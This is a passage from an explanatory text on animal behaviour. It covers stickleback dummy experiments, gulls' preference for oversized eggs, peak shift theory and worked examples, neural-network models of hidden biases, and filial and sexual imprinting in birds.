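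Red may therefore provoke attack, intimidate, or mark a strong rival whom some males will fight and others will avoid. We can't tell which by counting bites, because a male may leave a dummy alone out of fear or lack of interest. It would help to record how close he comes, how long he hesitates and whether he retreats. If red intimidates, he should keep further away from a red dummy than from one without red. If red marks a strong rival, the response should depend on the male's own strength, so a large, bright male should attack a red dummy that a small, pale one avoids. Moving the dummy from the edge of the territory to the nest would show how much the effect depends on location.

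Rowland's results don't fit the simplest intimidation explanation very well. If males bit the red dummy less because they feared it, we might expect the preference for the plain one to be strongest in males that attacked little, and to weaken when eggs made them more aggressive. But the preference was unrelated to a male's rate of attack, and it did not seem to change with eggs. This isn't decisive, since a male may attack little because he is poorly motivated rather than frightened.

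Some of the bites may also have been part of courtship rather than rivalry, since a dummy without red has the colouring of a female and males also attack females while courting them. Wright, Yong and colleagues report in *Male red throat coloration, pelvic spine coloration, and courtship behaviours* that males with redder throats courted more, while males with redder spines on the belly were more aggressive. Recording courtship movements as well as bites could show whether males were treating the plain dummy as a mate.

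### Red to a fish

All these experiments rely on people to judge what is red. Sticklebacks have four kinds of colour receptor and people have three, so a dummy that looks right to us could look wrong to a fish. Rowe, Baube and Phillips, in *Trying to See Red through Stickleback Photoreceptors*, measured the light reflected by the throats of 86 males. They showed people these colours on a screen in two versions, one calculated for human receptors and one for the fish's. People ranked the throats by redness in almost the same order both times. A model of how the fish's nervous system processes colour also gave nearly the same order.

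This is reassuring for studies that rank live males by the hue of their throats, but less so for studies that score the whole fish by eye. Those scores agreed only moderately with the hue rankings (a correlation of 0.50), and Rowe and colleagues suggest that the scorers were also considering how much of the fish was red. "Redder" may therefore mean a deeper colour in one experiment and a larger red patch in another.

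The result also doesn't cover the paint on a dummy. Paint can match the red of a throat to the human eye but reflect quite different ultraviolet light, so the dummy could still look strange to the fish. Rick and Bakker found that females least preferred males whose appearance lacked either ultraviolet or red. Their experiment concerned mate choice, though, and territorial males may not use ultraviolet in the same way.

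In ponds stained dark by decaying plants, male throats often appear black, and several freshwater populations have lost the red throat altogether. Tinghitella, Lehto and Minter (2015), in *The evolutionary loss of a badge of status alters male competition*, found that competition between males had changed along with the loss of the signal. Males in these populations still compete, though, so sticklebacks can evidently be rivals when none of them is red.

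Some newer experiments have better controls, though they address other questions. Kroken, Sæthre and colleagues (2021), in *Carotenoids-based reddish pelvic spines in nonreproducing female and male sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)*, tested whether red spines signal dominance outside the breeding season. Motors moved their dummies in circles at a constant speed, which avoids the problem of hand-held models. They also repeated the tests under green light, which makes red hard for sticklebacks to detect, so any preference that persisted must have had another cause. Red spines had no effect on which dummy the 51 fish approached or where they fed. We can infer little from this about how a breeding male defends his nest, and Kroken and colleagues still cite the 1937 experiments as evidence that a red throat elicits aggression in breeding males.

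A stickleback's own red colour may go with aggression in males but not in females. Yong and colleagues took 43 females from two populations in which females often have red throats, and showed them a duller female in a sealed chamber. The redder females did not bite more.

Anderson and McKinnon (2022) write that "disagreement persists" about what the stickleback's breeding colours are for. There is strong evidence that red influences females and contests between males, but much weaker evidence that it reliably makes a territorial male attack. Rowland's experiment contradicts that claim in the setting where it should hold. Red can probably both provoke and deter attacks, with the balance depending on the male and where he is, but nobody has shown exactly what determines the balance.

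### What an average can hide

In a hypothetical experiment, ten males each meet a red dummy and a plain one. Six of them bite the plain dummy 20 times and the red one 10 times, and the other four do the reverse. The averages are 16 bites for the plain dummy and 14 for the red. An experimenter who saw only these averages might conclude that colour hardly matters, although every fish bit one dummy twice as often as the other. If six males had bitten the red dummy more and four the plain one, the same experiment would seem to show a slight preference for attacking red.

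Rowland's overall tendency is also an average, and he reported that individual males varied considerably in how often they attacked. "Sticklebacks attack plain dummies" would therefore be no more reliable as a rule than the one it replaced. An experimenter has to test each male several times to find out whether the males really differ, because a single pair of counts could differ by chance.

Averaging over situations can mislead in the same way. Tinbergen treated the occupied territory and the empty one separately, and found that red makes a male approach in one and hold back in the other. If he had combined the two into a single score for how readily males approached a model, the effects could have cancelled out, and red would have seemed to make no difference.

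## Why do birds prefer oversized eggs?

A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will usually roll it back in with its bill, as will many other birds that nest on the ground. An experimenter can therefore put out different eggs and see which one the bird goes for first. In *The Study of Instinct*, Tinbergen described giving the oystercatcher, a black and white shorebird, a choice between an egg of its own normal size, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as a herring gull's. It chose the largest most of the time, even though that egg was about two and a half times as long as its own and far too big to sit on properly.

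The oystercatcher is a better illustration than a measurement, because "most of the choices" could mean 51 per cent or 99. The measurements come from work on herring gulls, which Tinbergen's group at Leiden began in the 1930s. Tinbergen found blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally effective, and the gulls also tolerated different sizes. Baerends then took up the question with Rudolf Drent and a team from the University of Groningen. They spent twelve breeding seasons on it between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999), in *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* recounts that Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling.

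### Two eggs on the rim of the nest

The Groningen team put two dummies side by side on the rim of a gull's nest and recorded which one the bird retrieved first. Tinbergen objected to side-by-side tests partly because an animal often responds to whichever dummy it sees first. Individual gulls also tend to favour one side of the nest. If a bird always takes the egg on its left, trials that always put the larger egg there will make the bird seem to prefer larger eggs.

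Swapping the eggs between trials would cancel out this habit on average, but it would waste most of the trials with a strongly one-sided bird. Baerends and his colleague Jaap Kruijt instead measured the habit in units of egg size. Suppose that a gull takes the left-hand egg whenever the two are identical. The experimenter puts larger and larger eggs on the right until the bird switches sides. If it switches when the right-hand egg is 20 per cent longer, then being on the left has the same effect on this bird as 20 per cent of extra length. The experimenter can now test colour on the same scale. If a green egg of ordinary length is just enough to draw the gull to the right, then being green also has about the same effect as 20 per cent of extra length. (These figures are invented.) This method allows differences in size, colour and speckling to be measured on a single scale.

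The team adjusted each test based on what the bird had just done, and compared this to "playing chess with the gulls". Baerends and Drent published the results in *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*. In a review of the volume, Delius (1984) found their case for the method convincing but thought they had not made its rules clear. Their test protocols suggested a good deal of arbitrariness, and another group could not easily have repeated the procedure. An experimenter who chooses the next pair of eggs by judgement can also unintentionally influence the results. Delius was still inclined to trust them, reasoning that good ethologists are usually better than standard methods.

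### What the gulls chose

The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg. Gulls became more likely to retrieve a dummy as its size increased, and they rolled in even the largest, which had about eight times the volume of their own eggs. There was no clear size at which they stopped preferring the larger egg. However, they also had a weaker preference for the normal size. Baerends and Drent concluded from the birds' behavior near the biggest dummies that the gulls were afraid of them. If they were right, the gulls' attraction to the dummies kept growing with size, but so did the fear that held them back. As with the sticklebacks' bites, though, the choices alone can't show whether fear was involved.

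Although the gulls preferred oversized eggs, they did not prefer exaggerated shapes. Dummies that were proportionally broader or longer than a real egg did slightly worse than dummies of the normal shape, unless they were also large enough to make up for it. Cylinders and prisms did even worse, though the gulls still retrieved and sat on them.

The gulls preferred green most, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. This is odd if they were looking for something like their own eggs, because brown was close to the most common background colour of real eggs. Blue ranked low even though gulls occasionally lay bluish eggs. The birds also preferred a pale background with dark speckles, and many small speckles to a few large ones. As Delius noted, the team did not match its paints to the colour scale it had used for real eggs, so we can't tell how far the preferred green was from the natural range.

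These preferences conflict with Tinbergen's report that most colours worked equally well, and with the account by the University of Groningen, whose museum keeps the eggs, that gulls care little about colour or dots. Different methods may explain the conflict with Tinbergen's report. A strongly motivated gull may accept a blue egg as readily as a brown one when offered only one, but still take the brown one first when offered both. Delius's summary of the full results deserves more weight than the museum's account.

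Size, shape, colour and speckling each added to a dummy's appeal, in line with the rule of heterogeneous summation. The team therefore combined the most attractive features in one dummy, which was 50% larger than a real egg, normally proportioned, green, and densely covered in dark speckles. The gulls clearly preferred it to real gull eggs. This was stronger evidence than a preference over the standard dummies, which were designed to imitate natural eggs but were for some reason less effective than real ones.

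### Peak shift

Psychologists had meanwhile found a similar effect, called peak shift, in trained animals. An animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most strongly to a new stimulus, which lies beyond the rewarded one and further from the unrewarded one. In the classic experiment, from 1959, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit by greenish light at 550 nanometres. Some birds also saw a second light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, and got no reward for pecking at it. He then tested all the birds on a range of wavelengths without any reward.

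Pigeons that had never seen an unrewarded light pecked most at about 550 nm, the rewarded wavelength. Those that had learned to ignore 555 nm pecked most at about 540 nm, even though they had never received food for pecking at it. The further the unrewarded light was from 550 nm, the smaller the shift. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist use these results to test their own theory, discussed below.

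The traditional explanation, from the psychologists Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull, is that training leaves two bell-shaped curves in the animal. One is a tendency to respond, centred on the rewarded stimulus, and the other is a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded one. What we observe is the difference between them. As an invented example, take a scale on which the trainer rewards responses at 50 and gives nothing at 40, and suppose that the holding back is half as strong:

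net response = exp(−(*x* − 50)²/200) − 0.5 exp(−(*x* − 40)²/200)

| Stimulus *x* | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 45 | 0.882 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 53 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 56 | 0.835 | 0.139 | 0.696 |
| 60 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |
| 70 | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.130 |

At 50 the first curve is at its top, so a small step to the right costs almost nothing. The second curve is falling steeply there, so the same step removes a good deal of the holding back. The net response therefore continues to rise past 50. To find the peak, set the slope to zero, which gives

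*x* − 50 = 0.5 (*x* − 40) exp(−(*x* − 45)/10)

and the solution is about 52.9. If the trainer moves the unrewarded stimulus from 40 to 30, the peak falls back to about 51.1, and at 20 the shift almost disappears. This is the pattern Hanson found. The animal doesn't need any liking for extremes. It only needs to have learned that one side of the rewarded stimulus is a bad bet.

The sum also implies that the response should be lowest somewhere beyond the unrewarded stimulus. Most experiments can't show this, because an animal that hardly responds to 40 can't respond much less to 35. In 1965 the psychologist Norman Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding six pigeons for pecking at nineteen different colours, which raised their responses to all of them. He then taught them to tell light of 550 nanometres from light of 560, and they responded least to a colour beyond the unrewarded one.

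Peak shift can be slight. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees to find sugar in artificial flowers of one colour and only water in another, then offered them six colours ranging from green to blue. The bees visited the colour next to the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded colour, about as often as the rewarded colour itself. A drop of strong sugar solution just before the test appeared to reduce even this small shift.

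### From pigeons to eggs

The bell-curve version of peak shift has trouble explaining the size of the effect in gulls. In the example above, an egg of normal length would sit at 50 and one twice as long at 100, where the net response is practically zero. Broader curves would still turn down at some point, but the gulls' preference for larger eggs showed no obvious sign of doing so.

Ghirlanda and Enquist argue that the bell curves are the problem, because adding or subtracting them can't produce a response that keeps rising. Such responses are common when a stimulus changes in intensity. In one experiment they cite, rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels but not 87, or the other way round. Rats rewarded for the louder noise responded more strongly to even louder noises, and rats rewarded for the quieter noise responded more strongly to even quieter ones. The second result rules out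 the explanation that animals simply find intense stimuli exciting.

Their alternative starts from the sense organs. A stimulus is a list of numbers, one for each receptor cell, giving how active that cell is. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum, over all the cells, of the activity under one multiplied by the activity under the other. Let *s*⁺ be a stimulus that the animal responds to strongly and *s*⁻ one that it responds to weakly. A new stimulus *s* then gets the score

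*d*(*s*) = *s*·*s*⁺ − *s*·*s*⁻

and a higher score means a stronger response. The score ranks stimuli without giving the actual number of pecks or retrievals.

For example, in a 1937 experiment, ringed plovers, small shorebirds that lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, preferred white dummies with black speckles. A model with two receptors can illustrate this, one responding to the egg's background colour and the other to a speckle, with the plain sand around the nest as *s*⁻. With invented numbers, sand gives activities of (0.5, 0.5) and a natural egg gives (0.6, 0.4). The natural egg's score is its overlap with itself, 0.52, minus its overlap with the sand, 0.50, which is 0.02. A white egg with black speckles gives (0.9, 0.1), and its score is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. The exaggerated egg scores higher because it differs from the sand in the same direction as a natural egg, but by more.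 Total activity is the same in all three cases, so overall brightness does not explain the difference.

The overlap rule also explains why only some preferences have a peak. When the wavelength of a light changes, some receptors become more active and others less. A light too far from the familiar one excites the wrong receptors, and its score falls. When a light becomes brighter, the same receptors become more active, and the score can rise until they reach their limit. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found both patterns throughout, in learned and inherited responses. They concluded that peak shift and supernormal stimulation don't differ in principle. Size seems to work like intensity, since a larger egg at the same distance covers more of the eye. Proportions and colour are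 more like wavelength, and the gulls' preferences did reverse when these were varied.

The theory fits much of the egg data, but not all of it. The gulls on Terschelling consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, yet they did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades. If lightness is a matter of intensity, they should have preferred white. Ghirlanda and Enquist reply that their rule describes an ideal case in which an animal has met only two stimuli, whereas real animals have met many.

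That reply points to the account's main weakness in explaining evolved responses. Hanson knew which light his pigeons had learned to ignore, but nobody knows which stimulus gulls evolved to ignore. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest the background of the nest, but pebbles, broken shells or chicks would be just as reasonable, and each would predict different preferences. If we choose this negative stimulus after seeing the results, we can explain almost any result, so a fair test would fix it in advance. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose such a test for the ringed plover, predicting that the bird will prefer its own egg to a plain sand-coloured one, and the plain one to a dark egg with light speckles. They call their account of the plover provisional until someone has tried a wider range of eggs.

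### Mistakes that cost nothing

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, offered a different kind of explanation, arguing that selection often acts against errors in only one direction. Suppose a gull's eggs are between 65 and 75 millimetres long, and the other rounded things near its nest are pebbles shorter than 50 millimetres. A gull that rolls in anything longer than 60 millimetres will treat every object it meets the same way as a gull that rolls in only things between 60 and 80 millimetres. The two will therefore leave the same number of chicks, and selection can't favour one over the other. If a biologist then offers them an egg 140 millimetres long, only the first gull will roll it in.

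This explains why selection would leave gulls open to giant eggs, but not why they prefer them, since the first gull treats normal and giant eggs alike. To explain the preference, we need to add that the response is graded, so that a gull is more inclined to retrieve larger objects. This may help it avoid pebbles and, if larger eggs give stronger chicks, rescue the best egg first. Nothing in the bird's history would have made this inclination weaken above the natural range of egg sizes. The gull then prefers a giant egg to a normal one because it is larger, just as it prefers an egg to a pebble.

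Staddon's argument explains why selection did not remove the preference, and the overlap rule describes how a nervous system might produce it, so the two are compatible. Both also depend on there being small objects that a bird does better to reject. Gulls do make mistakes with stones. In some colonies in Washington State, up to a tenth of ring-billed gulls' nests contained pebbles or other round objects, which were closer to gull eggs in size and shape than pebbles picked at random. The birds rolled these objects back into the nest if someone took them out. Gulls apparently filter by size and shape, but not very strictly.

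Unlike the overlap rule by itself, the asymmetry argument predicts that selection should produce an upper limit on preferred size if oversized objects turned up regularly and accepting them harmed the bird. The obvious species to check are those that receive foreign eggs from other birds, such as the hosts of cuckoos. Herring gulls are not in that position. Delius remarked that they are clearly under no pressure to recognise their eggs precisely, and he found it surprising that their arbitrary preferences are nevertheless so definite. Staddon's argument makes this less surprising, since a definite preference does no more harm than a vague one if the bird never gets to act on it.

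### Biases nobody selected for

In 1993 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak extended the idea of unselected preferences by simulating a very small neural network, with a grid of receptor cells for an eye, a middle layer of cells and a single output. The network had to respond to simple patterns representing long-tailed birds of its own species and ignore other patterns, including short-tailed birds. To imitate natural selection, Enquist and Arak changed the connections at random and kept the networks that did best. They then tested the successful networks on new patterns. Some of these, including birds with even longer tails, drew a stronger response than any pattern used during selection.

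That preference was a by-product of learning to tell two kinds of bird apart, and nobody had selected for it, which is why Enquist and Arak called such biases hidden. They suggested that real females have similar biases and that males have evolved ornaments to exploit them, so a long tail need not indicate a male's quality. This challenged biologists who thought that extravagant signals survive because they reliably indicate quality.

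Two years later, Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected that networks this simple are a poor guide to animals with real brains. They asked in their paper's title whether the field had developed "an exaggerated preference" for simple neural network models. An animal has to recognise a mate at different distances, from different angles and in changing light, and a system that can do this may have quite different biases from one that compares a few fixed patterns.

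The choice of patterns matters as well. Enquist and Arak's networks had to reject short tails and never had to reject overlong ones, so it isn't surprising that their preferences ran towards length. Had the simulation included a harmful species with very long tails, selection would have removed the networks that favoured them. The result therefore depends on the same asymmetry as Staddon's argument. What the simulation adds is a demonstration that the bias can arise without anyone building in a rule that bigger is better. It shows that such biases are possible, and that they can be easy to produce, but it can't tell us how often they occur in animals. (Whether much larger artificial networks respond to exaggerated inputs in the same way is a separate question.)

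### How common are supernormal responses?

The famous cases give a misleading impression of how common supernormal responses are, because textbooks leave out animals that prefer their normal eggs. In the egg experiments, gulls preferred exaggerated size and speckling but normal proportions. Laughing gull chicks, unlike herring gull chicks, did not peck more at an unnaturally long, thin bill. Birds also differ in how much they rely on the look of their eggs, so an oystercatcher's preferences are not a safe guide to a tern's. Noble and Lehrman's *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* cites Tinbergen's finding that terns returning to the nest use cues from the eggs far more than herring gulls or ringed plovers do.

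An animal can also prefer a supernormal stimulus without responding to it exclusively. Female sticklebacks offered two dummy males, one larger than any normal male, divided their courtship between them roughly in proportion to the dummies' sizes.

A subtler problem is that many experiments don't test stimuli outside the natural range. Biologists call a preference "open-ended" if it keeps rising up to the largest stimulus tested. If that stimulus is within the natural range, the result doesn't show a preference for the supernormal. Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, studied a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that lives and breeds in empty snail shells. They scanned a shell, printed copies that differed in one respect at a time, and gave each fish 20 hours to choose among seven of them. In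 most cases each fish repeated its choice four times. The fish had open-ended preferences for shells that were larger overall, longer, or wider at the opening.

The seven sizes ranged from three standard deviations below the average wild shell to three above it. The longest were about 60.6 millimetres, and the longest of 113 shells collected from the lake was 60.0. The fish therefore preferred shells about as large as the largest they could find in the wild. They might have preferred a 120-millimetre shell even more, or avoided it. Some of the copies were unnatural in another way, because unusually long wild shells are also unusually wide, and Bose and colleagues varied length and width separately. The fish's preference may well not have been a mistake, since a longer shell may let a fish retreat further from a predator and so be more useful. A bird that prefers a large wooden egg, by contrast,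 is choosing one that can't hatch.

People can easily overlook this last difference when they apply the idea to themselves. In The Scientist, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett introduced her book *Supernormal Stimuli* by asking how different our wars, health problems and love lives are from the misfiring instincts of animals. Other writers have described junk food, television and pornography as supernormal stimuli. The comparison may be right in some cases, but little evidence like that from gulls supports it. Baerends and Drent varied one feature at a time, measured its effect on a fixed scale, and compared the result with a real egg. A hamburger differs from ancestral food in dozens of ways, including its price, its advertising and the fact that someone else cooked it.

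Sugar is also a doubtful example of a cue that no longer indicates its target. The sweetness of a doughnut still indicates a source of energy. People who eat too many doughnuts get more energy than is good for them, but the cause may be how appetite switches off rather than an attraction to exaggerated sweetness. A calorie-free artificial sweetener is closer to the wooden egg. To show that it was supernormal, an experimenter would still have to find that people prefer it to sugar because it is sweeter than anything in nature.

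## What goes wrong when a young bird imprints on the wrong object?

Imprinting is a kind of early learning that happens within a limited period. Filial imprinting determines whom a young bird follows, and sexual imprinting influences whom it courts as an adult. A gosling that sees a person but no goose soon after hatching may follow the person and ignore geese. The gosling has learned most of the features that it follows, whereas a stickleback that attacks a red model doesn't have to learn what a rival looks like.

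*Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (Spalding, 1902; first published 1873) describes chicks that followed any moving object as soon as they could walk. By sight alone, they were as ready to follow a duck or a person as a hen. Hearing led them to a hen more reliably. Spalding kept nine chicks in a dark bag for a day or two after hatching, then put them down nine or ten feet from a box with a hen hidden inside. When the hen called, every chick headed for the box, although none had heard her before.

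Lorenz made imprinting famous in his 1935 paper on birds' companions. He noticed that newly hatched greylag geese would follow a human keeper but curlews would not. He also thought imprinting needed no reward, could happen only during a short period, and could never be undone. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, reviewed the later experiments and found good evidence that young birds imprint without food or warmth, but much less evidence for a strict time limit or for permanence.

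### Fifteen minutes with a red box

In a typical laboratory experiment, researchers hatch chicks in darkness and, when the chicks are about a day old, show them a conspicuous object, such as a rotating red box lit from inside. They return the chicks to the dark and later let them choose between the familiar object and a new one. The preference score is the percentage of a chick's approach that it directs at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object.

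A chick can imprint on an object that doesn't feed or warm it. Chicks imprint more readily on objects that move and make sound, but they will also imprint on things that stay still. Seeing the object seems to be rewarding in itself, since chicks learn to step on a pedal that brings a moving object into view.

*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes experiments in which chicks that spent 15 minutes with a red box or a blue cylinder preferred that object for at least two days. Chicks that spent an hour with it had about the same preference score, but their preference was more resistant to change when the researchers showed them the other object the next day. A preference score therefore doesn't measure how firmly a chick is attached.

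For a time, chicks also prefer something slightly different from what they have already seen. After 15 minutes with a coloured light, they pressed a pedal to see a light of another colour, but after an hour they no longer did. This preference may help a chick get to know its mother from several angles. Sleep also affects imprinting. Chicks that could rest between 5 and 11 hours after training began scored an average of 85 the next day, while chicks that the researchers kept disturbing during those hours scored 56, even though they could rest afterwards.

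The time limit is harder to measure. In a 1959 report, the psychologist Eckhard Hess found that ducklings responded most readily to a conspicuous object about 15 hours after hatching and hardly at all by 30 hours. But in 1970 other researchers got domestic chicks as old as ten days to start following an object that also made sounds. According to Bolhuis, the period in which a bird can imprint may end largely because of imprinting itself, since a bird attached to one object avoids new ones. Ducklings raised in diffuse light, with little to look at, stayed responsive for longer.

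Three of Spalding's chicks don't fit this explanation very well. He kept them hooded until they were nearly four days old, so they had seen little or nothing to become attached to. When he took the hoods off, they fled from him in terror. Spalding was sure that a day earlier they would have run towards him. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that fear of new things also grows with age. McCabe reports that thyroid hormones help to control the sensitive period, which also points to a cause other than imprinting.

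### What chicks prefer before they learn

If a chick imprinted on the first thing it saw, it would often imprint on a sibling or a stone. According to the two-part account of imprinting, unlearned preferences first steer the chick towards things that are likely to be a parent, and the chick then becomes attached to a particular one through learning. Some of these preferences are very simple. For example, ducklings approach objects larger than a matchbox and peck at smaller ones.

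*Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chicks are drawn to features that distinguish a hen from another chick. Hens are larger than chicks, and photographs of red junglefowl, the closest living relatives of the chicken's wild ancestor, showed that hens' heads are also darker and redder. The researchers hatched chicks in darkness and, within 14 hours, placed each one between two screens. One screen showed a large moving square, and the other five small ones with the same total area.

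Colour mattered more to the chicks than size, and size clearly mattered only when the squares were red. When all the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went to the large one first. When all the squares were yellow, 22 of 62 chicks never left the middle, while 16 went to the large square first and 24 to the small ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then set colour against size. Chicks spent about 72 per cent of their choosing time near five small red squares rather than one large yellow one, and about 85 per cent near one large red square rather than five small yellow ones.

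It is less certain that these preferences evolved for finding hens. A hen's head is only slightly reddish, while the squares were as red as the screen could make them. The large square was also a single object and the small ones were a group, so the chicks may have preferred one object to several. Chicks are also attracted to blue, as were the gull chicks that Thompson tested, and hens aren't blue. Freeland and colleagues say that the effect of colour could be due to brightness or to contrast with the white background.

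Chicks have a more elaborate preference for things with a head and neck. In a 1985 experiment, Bolhuis and two colleagues showed day-old chicks a rotating red box, a rotating stuffed junglefowl, or only white light. They tested some chicks two hours later and others after 24 hours. Training had the expected effect, and the trained chicks differed from the light-only chicks by the same amount at both times. But in all three groups, the chicks tested at 24 hours liked the stuffed fowl more than those tested at two hours. This was true even of chicks that had never seen the fowl, so learning about it can't explain the increase.

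This preference is unlearned in that a chick needs no experience of hens to develop it, but the chick does need some stimulation. Two hours in a running wheel in total darkness were enough, while chicks that sat undisturbed in the dark did not develop the preference. In later tests, chicks liked a stuffed head and neck as much as a whole fowl, and they preferred the whole bird to a cut-up one only if the pieces had no recognisable fowl features. They were equally willing to approach a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

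In *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, McCabe (2019) reports that damage to a small region of the chick's forebrain eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only weakened preferences for a stuffed fowl. The chicks apparently lost what they had learned but kept their attraction to heads and necks.

The unlearned preference does not limit what a chick can learn. Chicks that had already developed a clear preference for the stuffed fowl still learned to recognise the red box when researchers exposed them to it. In the wild, a chick with this preference usually stays near its mother and learns about her, but in a laboratory with no hen it learns about whatever objects are present.

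### A mistake that outlasts its cause

A gull chick that pecks at a painted stick will peck at its parent's bill at the next meal if someone takes the stick away. A chick that imprints on the wrong object may keep rejecting its mother even when she is available. One of Spalding's chicks had grown up without hearing a hen, and he tried to return it to its mother when it was ten days old. She followed it and tried to entice it in every way, but it kept leaving her and running to the house or to any person it saw, even though people drove it back dozens of times with a small branch. It spent a night under the hen and left her again in the morning.

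The source of the error is different too. The stick works on gull chicks because of how their response evolved, whatever their individual history. An imprinted chick learns normally, but its early environment supplies the wrong object. If it had hatched under a hen, the same process would have attached it to her. The two errors may still start in a similar way. A chick has to approach an object before it can learn about it, and it may first approach a red box for much the same reason that a gull chick pecks at a red stick. It then forms a lasting attachment to the box through learning.

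A chick's first preference can be replaced, but the new one may not last. In experiments in the 1960s, chicks that lived for three days with a coloured ball hanging in their cage came to prefer it to a ball of another colour. After three days with the second ball instead, they preferred that one. When other researchers repeated the experiment and then isolated the chicks for three days, the new preference did not last. Bolhuis and the ethologist Patrick Bateson later used objects that differed in shape and pattern as well as colour. Their chicks spent three days with the first object, three with the second and three with both, and went back to preferring the first. Exposure to the second object had changed the chicks' behaviour without erasing what they knew about the first.

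The type of first object also matters. Chicks that spent two days with a toy windmill could later become attached to a moving cup, but chicks that spent those days with a live hen could not. Attachment to a particular hen can still change. Chicks that had lived with one hen for three days came to prefer a second hen after three days with her, and only four hours of separation were enough for them to lose their preference for a familiar hen. The two-part account explains both results, since a hen's head and neck give her an advantage over a cup but not over another hen. It may therefore be harder to replace a correct attachment with a wrong one than to replace a wrong attachment with a correct one.

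### Learning whom to court

Contrary to what Lorenz believed, an experiment on cockerels suggests that filial imprinting does not fix a bird's later choice of mate. In 1980 Jean-Marie Vidal exposed male chicks to an artificial object for 15 days, starting on day 1, day 16 or day 31 after hatching, and tested them at five months. The two groups exposed earliest had become strongly attached to the object as chicks, but as adults they did not prefer to court it. The group exposed last had shown no clear attachment to the object but later had a strong sexual preference for it.

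Sexual imprinting also depends more on how the parents behave. Male zebra finches raised by one zebra finch parent and one Bengalese finch parent preferred to court zebra finches. This preference could have been inborn, but the zebra finch parents had also interacted with the young much more. When ten Cate reduced this contact, for example by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh, the males' preference shifted towards Bengalese finches.

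Courtship then helps make the preference harder to reverse. Zebra finch males raised by Bengalese finches usually sang to Bengalese females as adults. Living with a female zebra finch for three months reversed this preference in males that had not yet been tested, but males that had already had a series of preference tests with females still preferred Bengalese finches afterward.

Sexual imprinting can produce a preference for something the bird has never seen. In *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits* (2006), ten Cate and Verzijden painted the beaks of white zebra finches with nail polish while the birds were raising sons. In some families the mother's beak was orange and the father's red, and in others the colours were reversed. The grown sons met eight females whose beaks ranged from an exaggerated version of one parent's colour to an exaggerated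 version of the other's. They sang more to females with their mother's colour than to those with their father's, and they preferred the exaggerated version of their mother's colour to the colour itself.

An inborn liking for red can't explain this, because the preference ran in opposite directions in the two kinds of family. It looks like peak shift, with the mother's beak as the rewarded stimulus and the father's as the one to avoid. This makes it a better test than the egg experiments, in which nobody knew what gulls had evolved to ignore. It would still help to raise some sons with parents whose beaks are the same colour, since peak shift should disappear without a contrast. *Sexual Preferences of Female Zebra Finches* (Weary, Shackleton and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier experiment on daughters that included such families, but the daughters were offered only red and orange males,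 so the experiment could not have detected a preference for more extreme colours.

If sons in every generation prefer females slightly more extreme than their mothers, learning could drive the evolution of exaggerated ornaments. The experiment followed only one generation, so it didn't test this. The sons' preference also shows that a bird can develop a supernormal response without imprinting on the wrong object, because these males learned from their real parents and still preferred females unlike either parent.

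### The individual, the kind or the early exposure?

The target of a chick's following is whatever made following useful in the past. It could be the chick's own mother, any adult hen, or whatever the chick saw early in life. The last is probably not the target, because seeing something on the first day did not itself keep a chick warm, and was useful only because the thing it saw was usually its mother. Early exposure is better described as a cue that determines what the chick learns about. The reversal experiments support this, because a chick that simply sought whatever it had seen first would not switch to a second ball.

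Chicks can learn to recognise individuals. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed junglefowl, they preferred it to another with similar plumage. But they would presumably have followed a perfect copy just as readily, so the experiment shows how finely chicks can discriminate without showing whether they think of the hen as one lasting individual. Lorenz thought they didn't need to think of her that way.

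Other results suggest that young birds can learn something broader than the features of one individual. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred a new pair of matching objects to a pair that didn't match. In another experiment, chicks lived with a string of four table-tennis balls, and every four days the researchers replaced one ball with one of a second colour. These chicks had no clear preference for either colour at the end, whereas chicks whose whole string changed at once on day 17 still tended to prefer the original colour. The gradual change may have led chicks to treat all the versions as one companion. But these chicks had also seen the new colour earlier and for longer, and Bolhuis points out that a group whose string changed completely on day 10 would have been a better comparison.

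Sexual imprinting is much more likely to target a kind of bird rather than a particular individual, since a bird that courted its own mother would risk inbreeding. Young hens raised with one male spent more time with an unfamiliar male of the same strain than with either the familiar male or a male of another strain. Japanese quail preferred first cousins to both siblings and unrelated birds. Burley (2006) suggests in *An Eye for Detail* that zebra finches may imprint more readily on some traits than others, depending on whether the trait indicates family, sex or population. If so, early experience gives the bird examples, and evolved biases influence which of their features it uses to choose a mate.

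## Is there an innate releasing mechanism in the brain?

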